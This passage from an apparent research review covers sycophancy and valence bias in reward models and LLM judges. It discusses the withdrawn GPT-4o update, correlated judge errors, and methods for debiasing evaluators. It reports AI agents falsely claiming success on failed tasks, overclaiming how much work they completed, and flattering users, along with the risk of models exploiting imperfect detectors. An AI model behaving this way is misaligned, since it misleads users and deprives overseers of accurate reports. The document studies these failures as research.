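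The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. The paper warns that training against an imperfect detector risks teaching the model to exploit its errors, for example through selective framing that supports a belief without openly endorsing it. A valence penalty would also cancel rewards that some warm answers deserved. Endorsing a false belief is never the right answer, but a warm reply is sometimes the better one, and its merit would raise M₁ too. The rubric penalties and counterfactual training pairs described earlier also depend on defining the unwanted feature well.

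### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. By 27 April it had concluded that the updated model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI had reported in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

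OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

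Because training optimizes the total reward, a modest new signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than plain ones, and that half of the starting model's answers are flattering. At β = 0.1, training reduces that share to 5%. If user ratings then add 0.4 for flattery, flattering answers score 0.1 higher overall, and their share rises to 73%.

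Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and most users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both relied on what users liked.

The episode is evidence that training signals can amplify flattery in a deployed product, but not that a reward model contains a valence feature. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the causes, and the behaviour wasn't uniformly positive. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions, which a simple preference for pleasant text would discourage. A preference for agreeing with the user fits these effects better.

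### Why agreement between judges can mislead

Developers often check one judge's verdicts against another's. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each of three judges is right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers. If their errors are independent, an answer that all three approve has a 98% chance of being good. If the second and third judges each repeat 90% of the first one's mistakes, that chance is only 82%, barely higher than the 80% for one judge.

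*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so using judges from several companies would only partly prevent shared errors.

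These models were answering questions rather than grading, but Kim and colleagues then simulated grading by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated most models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own company.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern in actual grading. It compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error; the expected rate if errors were independent was 50.3%. For a second model of the same kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven datasets graded on a scale, the judges agreed with each other more than with human labels.

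Some of this could reflect errors in the human labels or different conventions for using the scale. On six of the seven sets, Jev and every LLM judge gave lower average ratings than people did, so the results don't point to a shared positivity bias.

Studies have found that judges share errors, but the idea that they share a valence bias is an inference. It is plausible because reward models inherit some values from their base models, so two evaluators built from the same base could inherit the same valence direction. If they did, their agreement that a cheerful answer was better would be weak evidence that it was.

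### Bad news and false success

Evaluators increasingly check reports from AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and then describe what they did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents handling customer-service requests such as refunds and flight changes. For each task, a program checked whether the agent had made the right changes. In 616 of 1,730 failures, the agent's last message claimed success.

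Five LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested on distinguishing false successes from real ones. Their best AUC was 0.64, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, although it had the advantage of training on labelled examples. Reviewing the 10% of records that each method ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge.

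The judges treated confident wording as a sign of completion. When two agents had both failed, one admitting it and the other claiming success, the judges rated the honest agent's task as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of comparisons. A judge asked whether a task is complete is right to fail the honest agent but wrong to accept the other's claim of success. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, an agent that had failed would receive a higher reward for hiding the failure.

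The measured effect concerns claims of success rather than cheerfulness. Phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" are positive, but they also state that the work is done. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest messages to sound like confident reports of completion, which flipped roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts. The rewriting changed the claim as well as the tone. Researchers could isolate valence by keeping a false claim such as "the refund has been issued" fixed and varying only how cheerfully the agent states it.

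Removing tone doesn't solve the problem. On a second benchmark, judges saw only a list of the agents' software commands, with no closing message, and their best AUC was 0.54. They seemed to mistake a long series of actions for a finished task. Judges that don't check what changed will miss false successes whether or not valence affects them.

Agents also exaggerate how much they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents reviewing collections of documents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, but it doesn't test this. It cites OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

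Honest reporting can also become unreliable when training ignores it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that when the reward depended only on solving the task, models' reporting of their own failures was unstable across repeated training runs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only when the answer was wrong, made the reporting more consistent. The β term in RLHF is the same kind of penalty.

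An evaluator biased against negative content would further discourage models from reporting failure, but this is still an inference. Ye and colleagues found that good answers lost many comparisons when rewritten in a gloomy or angry tone, but those answers were to mathematics and science questions. The equivalent experiment for oversight would compare accurate reports of good and bad news that are equally complete and confident.

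### Correcting the evaluator

Developers can also correct the evaluator itself, so that every model trained or checked with it benefits. One way is to subtract bias directions from a judge, as described earlier. Three others are to change individual neurons, to rebuild the reward from named features, and to replace the evaluator with a probe. Published tests of these three cover other features and tasks, so it is still unknown how well they work against a valence bias.

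In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present CIRM, a method that targets five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values. If those neurons carry only the unwanted feature, the model then scores answers as though they all had the same amount of it.

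CIRM changes less than 2% of the neurons and needs no retraining. The table shows its effect on two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. The last row gives the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO on each reward model's preferences.

| Test | GRM | GRM with CIRM | FsfairX | FsfairX with CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 88.96 | 89.13 | 86.68 | 86.80 |
| Better answer has fewer exclamation marks | 85.57 | 85.57 | 71.13 | 72.16 |
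| Better answer has fewer paragraphs | 90.68 | 89.61 | 75.63 | 74.91 |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 67.95 | 68.55 | 71.33 | 71.24 |
| Llama's win rate after training | 37.53 | 41.89 | 37.78 | 39.49 |

The gains on reward-model tests were tiny, and accuracy fell where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. The trained models improved more, though not in every case. With GRM, a trained Gemma model's unadjusted win rate fell slightly, from 57.24% to 56.62%. A simple length penalty raised Llama's adjusted win rate more than CIRM did, with both reward models, but it lowered the unadjusted rate. Shinoda and colleagues see CIRM's main advantage as avoiding this kind of trade-off.

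The exclamation-mark test is the closest to valence, and CIRM had little or no effect on it. To target valence, researchers would need to rate each answer's tone instead of counting punctuation. They would also need to check that the correction doesn't remove the signal for answer quality, as they would when removing a direction.

SARM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, builds the correction into the reward model's design. The model applies a sparse autoencoder, the tool used in *SAFER*, to the hidden state at the middle layer, discards all later layers and calculates

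r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M·z_M

where each z is the activity of one feature and each w is its learned weight. Changing one weight affects only answers that activate that feature. If a single feature represented pleasantness, setting its weight to zero would remove exactly that feature's contribution.

The largest version of SARM, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 71.8. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features evidently helped. But SARM scored only 68.5 on factual accuracy, compared with 82.9 for GPT-4.1, and its smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2 overall. It also requires developers to train an autoencoder and a new reward model, whereas CIRM works on an existing reward model.

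Zhang and colleagues tested the control by multiplying the weight of one safety feature, which raised rewards for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed other rewards. They didn't try this with valence, which may be spread over many features. GPT-4o labelled one negatively weighted feature "derogatory and offensive", but the feature was also active on advice about living frugally under an alias. Removing it would alter judgments of lawbreaking as well as of tone. A related design, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a small scoring network on similar features and was tested on truthfulness and safety.

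Probes could replace the evaluator's output. *JudgeBreak* fits linear probes to a language model's hidden states and uses them to pick the better of two texts. Across 95 settings, including summarisation, safety and creative writing, probes on Qwen3-32B were right 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or untuned GPT-5.4 judge. The probes came first in 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average partly reflects large wins in a minority of settings.

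The largest of these wins was on creative writing rated by experts, where probes reached 96% accuracy and reward models reached 11% to 15%. An evaluator that does this much worse than guessing consistently prefers something the experts disliked. That could be excessively upbeat language, but it could also be clichés or tidy endings, and these settings don't separate them.

Probes have drawbacks too. They need labelled examples, which an off-the-shelf judge doesn't, and some of their advantage may come from learning the particular raters' standards. Choosing the right layer added 8 percentage points on average, and the best layer differed between architectures. Every method stayed near chance where human raters disagreed with each other.

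A probe could also acquire a valence bias, since it learns whatever distinguishes the answers that raters preferred. But checking and refitting it would take little work. Its weights form a single direction, so researchers could compare that direction with a valence direction, then train a second probe on pairs matched for tone and see which verdicts changed.
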